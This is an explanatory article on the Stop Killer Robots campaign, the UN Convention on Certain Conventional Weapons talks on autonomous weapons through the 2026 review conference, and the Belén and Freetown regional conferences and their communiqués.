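# Stop Killer Robots at the Belén and Freetown conferences on autonomous weapons

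## The campaign, its treaty demand and the UN talks

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants governments to negotiate a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and regulating all others. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have never agreed to open treaty negotiations there. The coalition has therefore also worked with governments elsewhere, including at regional conferences in Costa Rica in February 2023 and in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Each conference ended in a communiqué, an agreed political statement without legal force, in which the participating states called for a "legally binding instrument", a common UN term for a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it.

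An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, without a human choosing each target. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, is an early example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal, then dives on the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. Other systems use camera images or heat shapes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban "Killer Robots"* (2025). An ordinary remotely piloted drone does not meet the definition, because its operator decides on every strike. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more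 talks* (2026).

The coalition launched in London in April 2013. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the UN General Assembly that it had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries by October 2025. A steering committee of member organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, directs the coalition. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign and does much of the legal research, often with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition in its early years. Article 36 is a small British organisation that works on the law of weapons and is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. In 2013 it put forward the phrase "meaningful human control", and the campaign has built its treaty demand around that phrase.

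### A treaty in three parts

The campaign's first demand is a ban on systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control. Such control requires a person to understand how the system works, including what will set it off, to be able to predict its effects in the place where it will operate, and to limit where and for how long it operates. These limits matter because a commander judges whether an attack is lawful on the facts at that moment. The longer a weapon searches, and the wider the area, the more likely it is that a bus has driven in or that soldiers have surrendered since the commander made that judgement.

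The campaign would also ban every system that targets people, however well its user controls it, because it objects to what it calls digital dehumanisation. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* defines this as reducing human beings to data points and then using those data to make decisions that harm them. A weapon that targets people has to represent a person as a pattern of heat, shape or movement. The campaign objects to letting a machine kill on the basis of any such pattern, so more accurate sensors would not resolve the objection.

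All remaining autonomous weapons would be subject to positive obligations, or duties to act. States would have to keep each use under meaningful human control, for instance by restricting the types of target, the area and the duration. The Harpy targets equipment, so the ban on targeting people would not cover it. Its legality under such a treaty would depend on whether its users could foresee which transmitters it might find and could limit its search.

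Diplomats call this design "prohibitions and regulations", or the two-tier approach. Supporters also believe it would remedy a gap in accountability. According to Human Rights Watch, prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable acts of a machine the operator could not understand, and victims would face serious legal obstacles in suing the programmers.

### The consensus rule in Geneva

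The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a proposal. They also adopt each working group's mandate by consensus, and a group can do only what its mandate allows. One government can therefore stop a negotiation before it begins, and to keep the talks going, the others have to weaken the wording until that government drops its objection.

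In November 2023, for example, the parties told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW's working group on lethal autonomous weapons, to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" that every party could accept, without specifying what kind of instrument. The group could draft passages for a treaty but could not negotiate one, as Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out. Human Rights Watch blames the pattern on a handful of military powers, above all India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The most recent CCW protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

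Stop Killer Robots also had a grievance about who could take part in the talks. When formal time ran out at the GGE's May 2023 meeting, delegates continued informally, and Russia asked that campaigners and the Red Cross leave the room. The campaign said many states opposed the request. It concluded that states wanting progress should turn to structures "capable of moving forward".

The campaign had several alternatives to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in mind. One was the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its members include countries that have never joined the CCW, and its debates can cover policing and human rights as well as armed conflict, the CCW's subject. Another option was a stand-alone process. In the 1990s, and again in the 2000s, governments that had failed to get a ban through the CCW negotiated outside it with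 whichever states were willing, producing the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Regional meetings could support either option. States that broadly agreed could settle a common position there, without the main opponents present, and then argue for it as a bloc in New York and Geneva.

### The case against a treaty

Russia set out its objections in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, a larger meeting that the parties hold about every five years. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate said that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence. He saw no convincing argument for further bans or limits. He said that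 human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes, and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. The General Assembly accepted a weaker version of this last point in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), recognising that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

Türkiye went further at the GGE's final session, where its delegate said that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis of one, according to the UN transcript. The delegate also insisted that the word "must" in the group's text restated existing duties and bound each state only as far as that state had already accepted them. Türkiye, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Its position is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough, because it shows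 that existing law differs from one state to the next. Austria, which wants a treaty, warned the September meeting about such differences, saying that many national interpretations would undermine the law.

Where to negotiate is a separate question, and states can prefer the CCW without rejecting new rules. Russia called discussion outside the CCW counterproductive. The United Kingdom described the convention as "uniquely suited" to the subject because it brings together legal, military and technical experts, and China supported developing rules within it. The practical objection behind this preference is that a treaty made without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that have no such weapons and would change little on the battlefield. The campaign answers in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that states which still value international law should go ahead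 without the unwilling ones, to protect established norms and to show that making rules still works.

Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties have long argued that a ban stigmatizes a weapon, so that allies, manufacturers and banks avoid it and even governments outside the treaty face consequences for using it. The record partly supports them. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 five European members of the Mine Ban Treaty moved to leave because they feared Russia. Stigma seems to restrain governments while they feel fairly safe, so it may not work against autonomous weapons, which armies at war are now adopting.

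### From the 70-state statement to the 2026 review conference

In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly on behalf of 70 states, then the largest cross-regional statement on the subject. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. He repeated the call that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Their joint appeal gave the campaign a deadline. They renewed the appeal in New York in May 2025 and again in August 2026, when Spoljaric warned of a "moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

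The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each text goes first to the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament questions in the autumn, and then to the full Assembly. The figures below are full Assembly votes for 2023 to 2025 and, for 2026, the committee's vote of 29 October, which Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

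| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | That CCW parties complete the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support held steady as the requests became more ambitious, but the opposition changed. In 2024 the three votes against came from Belarus, North Korea and Russia. In 2026 the United States and Israel joined them. The Assembly never took on the negotiations itself. Stop Killer Robots complained in 2024 that a few highly militarised states had cut the resolution down and kept formal work on an instrument inside the CCW.

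Officials from 96 countries attended the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. At least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW. The meeting was informal and had no power to make decisions. In Geneva that September, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, about a third of the CCW's parties, saying they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the GGE chair's draft, the rolling text. By August 2026, the campaign counted more than 70 states that held this position.

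The GGE met twice more, in March 2026 and again from late August, and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the outcome monumental. The report contains a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility. The group based the description on what a system can do and declined to base it on the system's intended purpose, so a manufacturer cannot easily argue that a weapon is excluded because autonomy is only one of its modes. But Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Even before those cuts, the campaign had criticised the draft for leaving out any ban on systems that target people.

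The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had asked for negotiations to produce a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead, and a clear majority backed his plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then cut back behind closed doors. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and its ending matches the news agencies' reports. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".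 By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

States have agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they have not authorised treaty negotiations or settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. Because the process requires consensus, any party can still block a binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" while granting that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The deadline that Guterres and Spoljaric set will pass with no negotiations under way.

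States can start negotiations within the CCW without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 allows any state to propose a protocol in writing to the Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 states, a negotiating conference must follow, and it is also open to non-parties. In August 2026, the campaign's list of states ready to negotiate on the rolling text included 66 CCW parties, one more than required. But those governments had endorsed the draft as it stood before the September cuts, and few have said whether they would convene a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States.

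## The Costa Rica conference of February 2023

The CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, had also ended without a mandate to negotiate rules. On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted governments from Latin America and the Caribbean in Belén, a town near San José, to discuss autonomous weapons outside the convention. It was the first regional intergovernmental conference on the subject. On the second day the governments adopted the Belén Communiqué, in which they agreed to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

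Costa Rica organised the conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican member of Stop Killer Robots. In 2021, FUNPADEM and three ministries had launched a national campaign, "For a country free of autonomous weapons", according to the conference announcement, Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The government presented the conference as a natural step for a neutral country without an army. It also had recent experience of this kind of diplomacy, because a Costa Rican ambassador had chaired the UN conference that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, a member of the Costa Rican team at those negotiations, had become vice-minister for multilateral affairs by 2023 and recommended the new initiative to campaigners and diplomats.

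Costa Rica hoped the conference would revive the international debate and so help negotiations, both in the CCW and in other forums. Its announcement did not present the conference as a break with the Geneva talks. Some of the campaigners who attended wanted much more from it than Costa Rica did.

The campaign's own contribution is hard to establish. In its *Annual Report 2022*, Stop Killer Robots wrote that it and FUNPADEM had "supported" the conference, but did not explain how. It also wrote that the communiqué followed diplomatic consultations in New York and Geneva. It dated the event to February 2022, which is a year too early and outside the period the report covers. The coalition gave its members $309,200 in small grants that year for work in 30 named countries. Costa Rica is not among them, although the programme also paid for unnamed regional projects in Latin America.

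The campaign knew roughly what the governments would agree to. About a week before the conference, its government relations manager, Ousman Noor, wrote in Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that he expected a communiqué calling for negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. He could have learned this by helping to write the text or by talking to diplomats during the consultations. No available account shows that the coalition paid for the conference, lent it staff or drafted the communiqué. There is much better evidence of what its members did in Costa Rica that week.

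### The campaign's own meeting in San José

Stop Killer Robots held its fourth global meeting, the first since the Covid-19 pandemic, in San José from 20 to 22 February, the three days before the government conference. The coalition counted 70 campaigners from 29 countries, while Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* puts the number of campaigners at 68. The coalition used money from a peace prize it had won in 2020 to pay for ten young campaigners to attend.

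The organisers named the meeting the Digital Dehumanisation Conference. Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who had earlier worked for Human Rights Watch, attended and described how the campaign's message had changed. The campaign had first concentrated on weapons that escape meaningful human control. It later demanded a ban on all systems that target people, and with this demand came a renewed interest in human rights. The meeting devoted a session to human rights, which the CCW talks had sidelined because they deal mainly with the law of war.

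Campaigners also discussed where governments should negotiate. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, presented a report by the two organisations on possible forums. It set out the drawbacks of the CCW's consensus rule and recommended either a General Assembly process or a stand-alone one.

The campaign invited Guillermet-Fernández and representatives of several other states to the closing session. "We cannot wait any longer," he told the campaigners, and discussed with them the political difficulties ahead. Costa Rica in turn let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference. These organisations could not count on the same access in Geneva, where three months later Russia asked for campaigners to leave the room.

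### Speeches to the governments

Docherty sat on an expert panel and, in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, concentrated on the two kinds of system that the campaign wants to ban. She objected to weapons that target people because of discrimination as well as the familiar concern about dignity. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a "target profile", a set of criteria such as weight or heat signature. She said that apparently neutral criteria can still reproduce the biases of programmers and society, as AI had already done in other fields. A government could also discriminate deliberately, for example by treating a beard as a sign that someone is a man of fighting age.

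Docherty based her case against weapons without meaningful human control on the law of war. Soldiers must tell civilians from combatants and must spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. To do this they sometimes rely on cues as slight as a tone of voice, which Docherty thought machines would struggle to read. Even if engineers solved that problem, she argued, proportionality would remain an obstacle. This rule forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The test is what a reasonable commander would conclude at the time, and she doubted that anyone could program such judgement in advance for every situation.

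A defender of these weapons could reply that the commander judges proportionality before launch, so the machine does not need to. That reply is good for a short strike on a known military target, but weak when a weapon searches for hours while the situation on the ground changes. Docherty's argument therefore supports limits on time and area more firmly than it supports a ban, unless a weapon is so unpredictable that such limits would not help.

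Docherty also spoke about policing. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Officers can often calm a situation by talking, but she said a machine could not negotiate in this way and people would be less likely to surrender to it.

At the end she asked the governments to leave the CCW. She said it had been useful for discussion, but nothing indicated that negotiations would ever be possible there. Like-minded states working outside it, she said, had produced strong treaties "in 15 months or less". The bans on landmines and cluster munitions did take about that long once governments started the separate processes. But both weapons had already injured many civilians, whose evidence helped persuade governments, while campaigners against autonomous weapons were mostly warning of future harm.

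On the second day, other speakers from outside government supported a treaty. Hayato Yamashita of Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, called for a treaty to regulate autonomy in weapons, according to the organisation's *SGI Representative Speaks at Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He had attended the campaign's own meeting earlier in the week. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of AI, also made a statement. The institute welcomed the conference in its *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) as a way of "gradually sidelining the UN forum in Geneva".

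The region's governments did not go that far in their communiqué, which leaves open where states should negotiate and mentions the CCW alongside "other multilateral fora". *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a paper from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic by Docherty and Mary Wareham, reports that Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the idea of acting outside the CCW, for instance in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

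Thirteen states from outside the region sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. As observers, Russia and the United States, two of the four main opponents of a treaty, could listen and argue but could not veto the region's text. The other two, India and Israel, did not send observers.

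Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN and Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the conference that their institutions wanted binding rules. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (2023), Spoljaric asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those "designed or used to target humans directly". This is close to the campaign's position, although the ICRC's test is whether users can predict a weapon's effects, while the campaign's is meaningful human control. The ICRC is also more specific about the weapons that would remain legal. *Autonomous weapons* (2023), an ICRC statement from that May, recommends using them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present.

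Spoljaric reminded the delegates that many of their governments had helped to create the nuclear ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty. They had also helped to stop the CCW from adopting weaker rules on cluster munitions than those in the 2008 convention. She urged them to commit as a region to negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they did so the next day.

### Counting the states behind the communiqué

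Most accounts say 33 states endorsed the communiqué. That would be every independent state in Latin America and the Caribbean, but Docherty and Wareham wrote that "nearly every country" had endorsed it and gave the number as "over 30".

In *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (Scoop, 2023), the campaign's New Zealand branch listed 29 regional states as participants but attributed the communiqué to 33. The list omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These states may have agreed to the text during the earlier consultations without sending anyone to Belén, but the branch did not explain the difference.

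The ICRC's figures also vary. It referred to "more than thirty" states in March 2023. Spoljaric wrote of 33 that spring, in a text reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, and the ICRC's May statement gave 32. Only an official list of the endorsing governments could settle the number, and none of these accounts includes one.

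### The campaign's reaction and the texts from The Hague

Stop Killer Robots praised the governments for "genuine political leadership in showing a way forward". Article 36, which coordinated the campaign's staff at the time, conceded in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that the communiqué set no specific roadmap. But it thought the conference had made political work outside the CCW seem normal, given other regions a model, and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat in the Geneva talks.

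Some members read more into the communiqué than its central call supports. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, welcomed "the decision to work in alternative forums" in the organization's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), although the governments had kept the CCW open as an option. In *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK) inferred from the word "prohibitions" that the governments would like to ban systems that target humans, but a state could use that word and mean a much narrower ban.

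The campaign also compared the communiqué with two voluntary texts released on 16 February, a week before the conference, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the summit, where Bonnie Jenkins, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, presented an American political declaration. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) describes the declaration as a set of best practices that draws on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It asks states to design and test military AI carefully, comply with the law of war and minimise unintended bias. Jenkins argued that AI would make the use of force more precise and so help to protect civilians.

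The Dutch government issued the other text, a "call to action" on the responsible military use of AI, and listed 57 countries as supporters. The call to action tried to balance two risks. Armies that adopt AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, and armies that adopt it without enough testing may cause unintended harm.

Noor called the American commitments among the weakest any state had proposed. The declaration contains no prohibitions and specifies no limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate. He pointed out that it also fell short of what Washington had accepted in the CCW, where the United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, had submitted a written proposal recognising that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons. The American delegation seemed to treat the two positions separately. At an online CCW consultation on 20 February it suggested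 discussing prohibitions and regulations as two themes and did not mention the new declaration, as Varella (2023), in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*, noted with surprise.

On 6 March, Wareham told the GGE in *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* that the communiqué was "significantly stronger" than either text from The Hague. She objected that both Hague texts allow states to go on developing autonomous weapons as long as they comply with existing law, and she feared that this would encourage more investment.

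She was right that the Latin American and Caribbean governments had asked for more. But their communiqué has no more legal force than the other two texts, and they probably gave up less by signing it. Docherty and Wareham named ten countries that were investing heavily in these technologies, and none of them is in the region. The United States was on their list, so its declaration, though weak, at least came from a government that had such weapons to restrain.

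The communiqué also did not change the main opponents' positions. At the same session in Geneva, Russia, India and Israel warned that they would not negotiate a legal instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023). The campaign was more encouraged by new proposals for legal rules from Austria, Pakistan and Palestine.

### What the region's governments did next

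The governments repeated their call through regional bodies. In March 2023 the foreign ministers of the Central American Integration System (SICA) adopted a joint communiqué on the urgent need for an instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Nicaragua, a SICA member, had not been on the attendance list for Belén. That same month the Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo adopted a special statement on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots credits this statement to 22 heads of state, and the ICRC treated it as an endorsement of the Belén text. The Ibero-American group includes Spain, Portugal and Andorra, so the subject had now reached three European governments through a mostly Latin American forum.

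The Organization of American States and the Central American Parliament passed resolutions later that year, according to the ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, and in September the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration. Many of the same states belong to several of these bodies, so the growing number of texts reflects persistence more than new support.

Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that his country would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico. André (2023), in *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General*, said that this was in line with what governments had agreed in Belén. His statement is the clearest link between the conference and the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed that December. The resolution also had other sources. Stop Killer Robots (2023)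 traced it to the 70-state statement that Austria had delivered in October 2022, four months before the conference, and credited the text to a group of states from several regions.

No Latin American or Caribbean government voted against the resolutions of 2024 and 2026, though the totals do not show whether any of them abstained or were absent. Voting in favour was a modest commitment. More than twice as many states voted for the 2026 resolution as Stop Killer Robots had listed that August as ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft.

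In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in Geneva that went further than the Belén Communiqué by committing its supporters to a particular draft. Only 12 of the 42 states behind it came from Latin America and the Caribbean, little more than a third of the number usually credited with the communiqué. This is weak evidence that the others had changed their minds, because a government could dislike the draft while still wanting a treaty, and several Caribbean states have never joined the CCW, where the negotiations in question were held. Even so, well over 12 of the region's states are parties to the CCW, so some governments that had called for urgent negotiations in 2023 did not add their names to the 2025 statement.

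## The Freetown conference of April 2024

On 17 and 18 April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown for the first African intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons. In the Freetown Communiqué, the delegates committed to supporting the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots says it supported the meeting, but there is much less evidence of what it did there than of what it did at Belén.

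### How Sierra Leone came to host

Sierra Leone offered to host the conference after the UN passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, according to the country's submission in the Secretary-General's 2024 report to the UN General Assembly. Austria had introduced the resolution with 43 co-sponsors (Stop Killer Robots, *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). Sierra Leone co-sponsored it, and its president, Julius Maada Bio, said the country had played a "pivotal role" in the drafting. *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Fullah, 2024) overstates that role by crediting the resolution to Sierra Leone's initiative.

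In February 2024 the UN asked all states for their views on these weapons, and the Secretary-General's report included the replies that arrived by 25 May. A conference in April could give West African states a common text to send in time. Sierra Leone had also just joined the Security Council for the first time in more than fifty years. In an announcement reported in Owl Press' *Sierra Leone to Host ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), the government linked the conference to that seat, which it called a platform for defending a rules-based world order.

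The idea for the conference came from Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva, headed by Ambassador Lansana Gberie, who became its chief organiser. On 4 April he briefed the Geneva ambassadors of the other ECOWAS states. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, who had promoted the Belén conference as Costa Rica's vice-minister and was by then its ambassador in Geneva, also spoke at the briefing, according to AYV News' *Freetown to host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024). The two governments had already joined Nigeria and 11 other states in proposing a draft protocol to the CCW that would ban systems operating without meaningful human control.

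Before the conference opened, the organisers expected it to end with a document agreed by consensus. Someone had probably drafted one in advance, as seems likely for Belén too, but none of the accounts identifies the author.

In Freetown the government worked with the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a local non-governmental organisation. *As it Ends 2-Day Conference in Freetown… ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué* (Conteh, 2024) reports that Francess Piagie Alghali, the deputy foreign minister, credited the Centre and her ministry with a pivotal role in organising the event. Fullah mentions logistical support and reports that funding had been secured, but does not name the funder.

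### The campaign's part

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* describes the meeting as "supported by Stop Killer Robots". The coalition had also described Belén as "supported", and it did not explain the word in either case. Its news item, *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*, reports the outcome and quotes Bio but does not mention any role for the campaign. The annual report gives far more detail about a larger conference that Austria held in Vienna later that month. For that conference, the coalition lobbied alongside the Austrian government for wide attendance, ran its own forum with 180 registrants and, with two member organisations, sponsored ten young delegates. It would probably have reported any comparable work in Freetown.

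Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, is the only documented speaker from the campaign's leadership. On an expert panel about risks to international peace and security, he spoke about how prohibitions and regulations could strengthen the existing rules, according to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*. Article 36 had coordinated the campaign's staff at the time of Belén, but nothing shows that Moyes still did so in April 2024. The coalition changed its governance that year, and by the end of the reporting period it had an executive director in Geneva and a steering committee of nine organisations, including Article 36. Moyes's speech has not been published, so it is unclear whether he pressed for the ban on systems that target people, the demand most likely to divide governments.

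Article 36 also put the communiqué and Bio's speech on its website, and the campaign's annual report links to that copy of the communiqué. Alghali thanked "International NGOs" and local groups for their part in the adoption. This is consistent with campaigners having advised the organisers but does not show that they wrote or changed any of the text.

In Costa Rica, the campaign was clearly linked to the organisers, because the government's partner, FUNPADEM, was a member of the coalition. The Centre in Freetown may also have been a member, but neither the campaign nor the government described it that way. No account of the Freetown conference names a West African campaigner. The coalition is not known to have held its own meeting beforehand, and there is no published speech from Freetown comparable to the one Bonnie Docherty gave in Belén.

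The campaign's work in West Africa is easier to trace after the conference. Between June 2024 and March 2025 it gave its members $232,280 in small grants, partly for work in Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. The grants began too late to have paid for anything at the conference, but the conference may have influenced where the campaign spent them. A Nigerian campaigner joined its delegation to the Geneva talks in August 2024. World BEYOND War Africa, a peace group, approached members of parliament in Senegal, The Gambia, Togo and Nigeria about a pledge to urge their governments to negotiate a treaty. The pledge gained its first African signatories in 2024, including Modou Lamin B. Bah of The Gambia.

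### The case for West Africa

Bio opened the conference as the president of a country that had been through a civil war. A former soldier, he had served among the first peacekeepers in neighbouring Liberia in the early 1990s. While Docherty had based her case in Belén on discrimination and the law of war, Bio (2024), in *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio*, concentrated on who else might obtain the weapons. He warned that they are easy to copy and transfer, and that insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them against "already fragile societies". In its announcement, the government had similarly said that African states with weak security institutions are especially exposed.

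The danger is plausible, but a treaty would reduce it only indirectly. Armed groups do not sign treaties, and rules on how an army controls its weapons do not stop anyone from selling them. Limits on production and transfer would help more, though much of the technology has civilian uses and is hard to keep from armed groups. Sierra Leone seemed to recognise this in its submission to the UN, which asked for both a global treaty and regional standards on buying, transferring and deploying autonomous weapons.

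The African Union's representative, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, recommended including autonomous weapons in "the ECOWAS Convention". He presumably meant the region's 2006 treaty on small arms, which bans transfers unless ECOWAS grants an exemption. West African governments could then enforce a rule among themselves without waiting for the CCW. Bah also wanted a common African position and asked Sierra Leone to use its seats on the Security Council and the African Union's Peace and Security Council to promote regulation.

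In an interview that June with Ighobor (2024), *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*, Gberie said that larger military powers were investing in weapons that reduce human control, and that this spending benefits manufacturers and draws money away from peacebuilding and development. He gave no figures. Most of the spending he described is by countries outside Africa, so it would cost the region money only if aid budgets shrank or African governments felt they had to buy such weapons too. He also worried about military dominance, saying that powerful states dislike losing soldiers and that machines would let them inflict casualties while taking few themselves.

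When Ighobor asked what would make negotiations difficult, Gberie addressed the common complaint that a treaty is useless if the countries with the weapons stay out. He said international law allows accountability to be determined "whether states are parties or not". As a general rule this is wrong, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A prohibition can bind other states if enough states come to treat it as customary law, but a state that objects persistently from the start is usually exempt. Gberie's argument about the moral weight of a majority was stronger.

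Bio was more cautious than the campaign. He called the prospect of machines making life-and-death decisions "deeply troubling", but asked for "rigorous debate and careful consideration" and did not propose a ban on weapons that target people. He also said that Sierra Leone was not against new technology. He wanted West African states to shape global norms and not be "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them".

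The speakers did not agree on where negotiations should take place. In a video message, Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN urged delegates to take part in the CCW's working group. Article 36 wrote after the conference that certain states would keep blocking a treaty there and recommended the General Assembly instead.

### Which governments were represented

ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) was issued on behalf of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" but does not list them. Of the 15 members ECOWAS had at the time, only Sierra Leone and The Gambia can be confirmed as attending. The Gambia's foreign minister, Mamadou Tangara, spoke at the opening. ThisDay SL's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024), a report from the Sierra Leonean foreign ministry, mentions other ECOWAS foreign ministers but does not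 name them.

The gap matters most for Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. The ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, so they were still formally members in April, although ECOWAS had suspended all three from its decision-making bodies after their coups. Mali had voted against the 2023 resolution in the General Assembly. Niger had voted against it in the First Committee and then abstained in the final vote. Endorsing a call for urgent treaty negotiations four months later would have been a sharp change of course for either government, and nothing suggests that either did so.

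Sierra Leone nevertheless presented the communiqué to the UN as "the agreed position" of the ECOWAS states. It cited the attendance of participants from the highest levels of government, including a head of state, who was Sierra Leone's own president. The communiqué, however, describes a common regional position as something its signatories still have to work towards. *Bio commits to addressing autonomous weapons challenges* (Kamara, 2024) reports that Gberie told journalists after the adoption that the conference would help to forge such a position. It is safest to read the communiqué as the view of the governments that attended, which may have been most of the 15.

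Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger formally left ECOWAS in January 2025, which reduced it to 12 members and weakened Bio's argument. The three countries have some of the region's strongest jihadist groups, so any future ECOWAS rule on transfers would be hardest to apply where armed groups are most likely to want the weapons.

### ECOWAS states after Freetown

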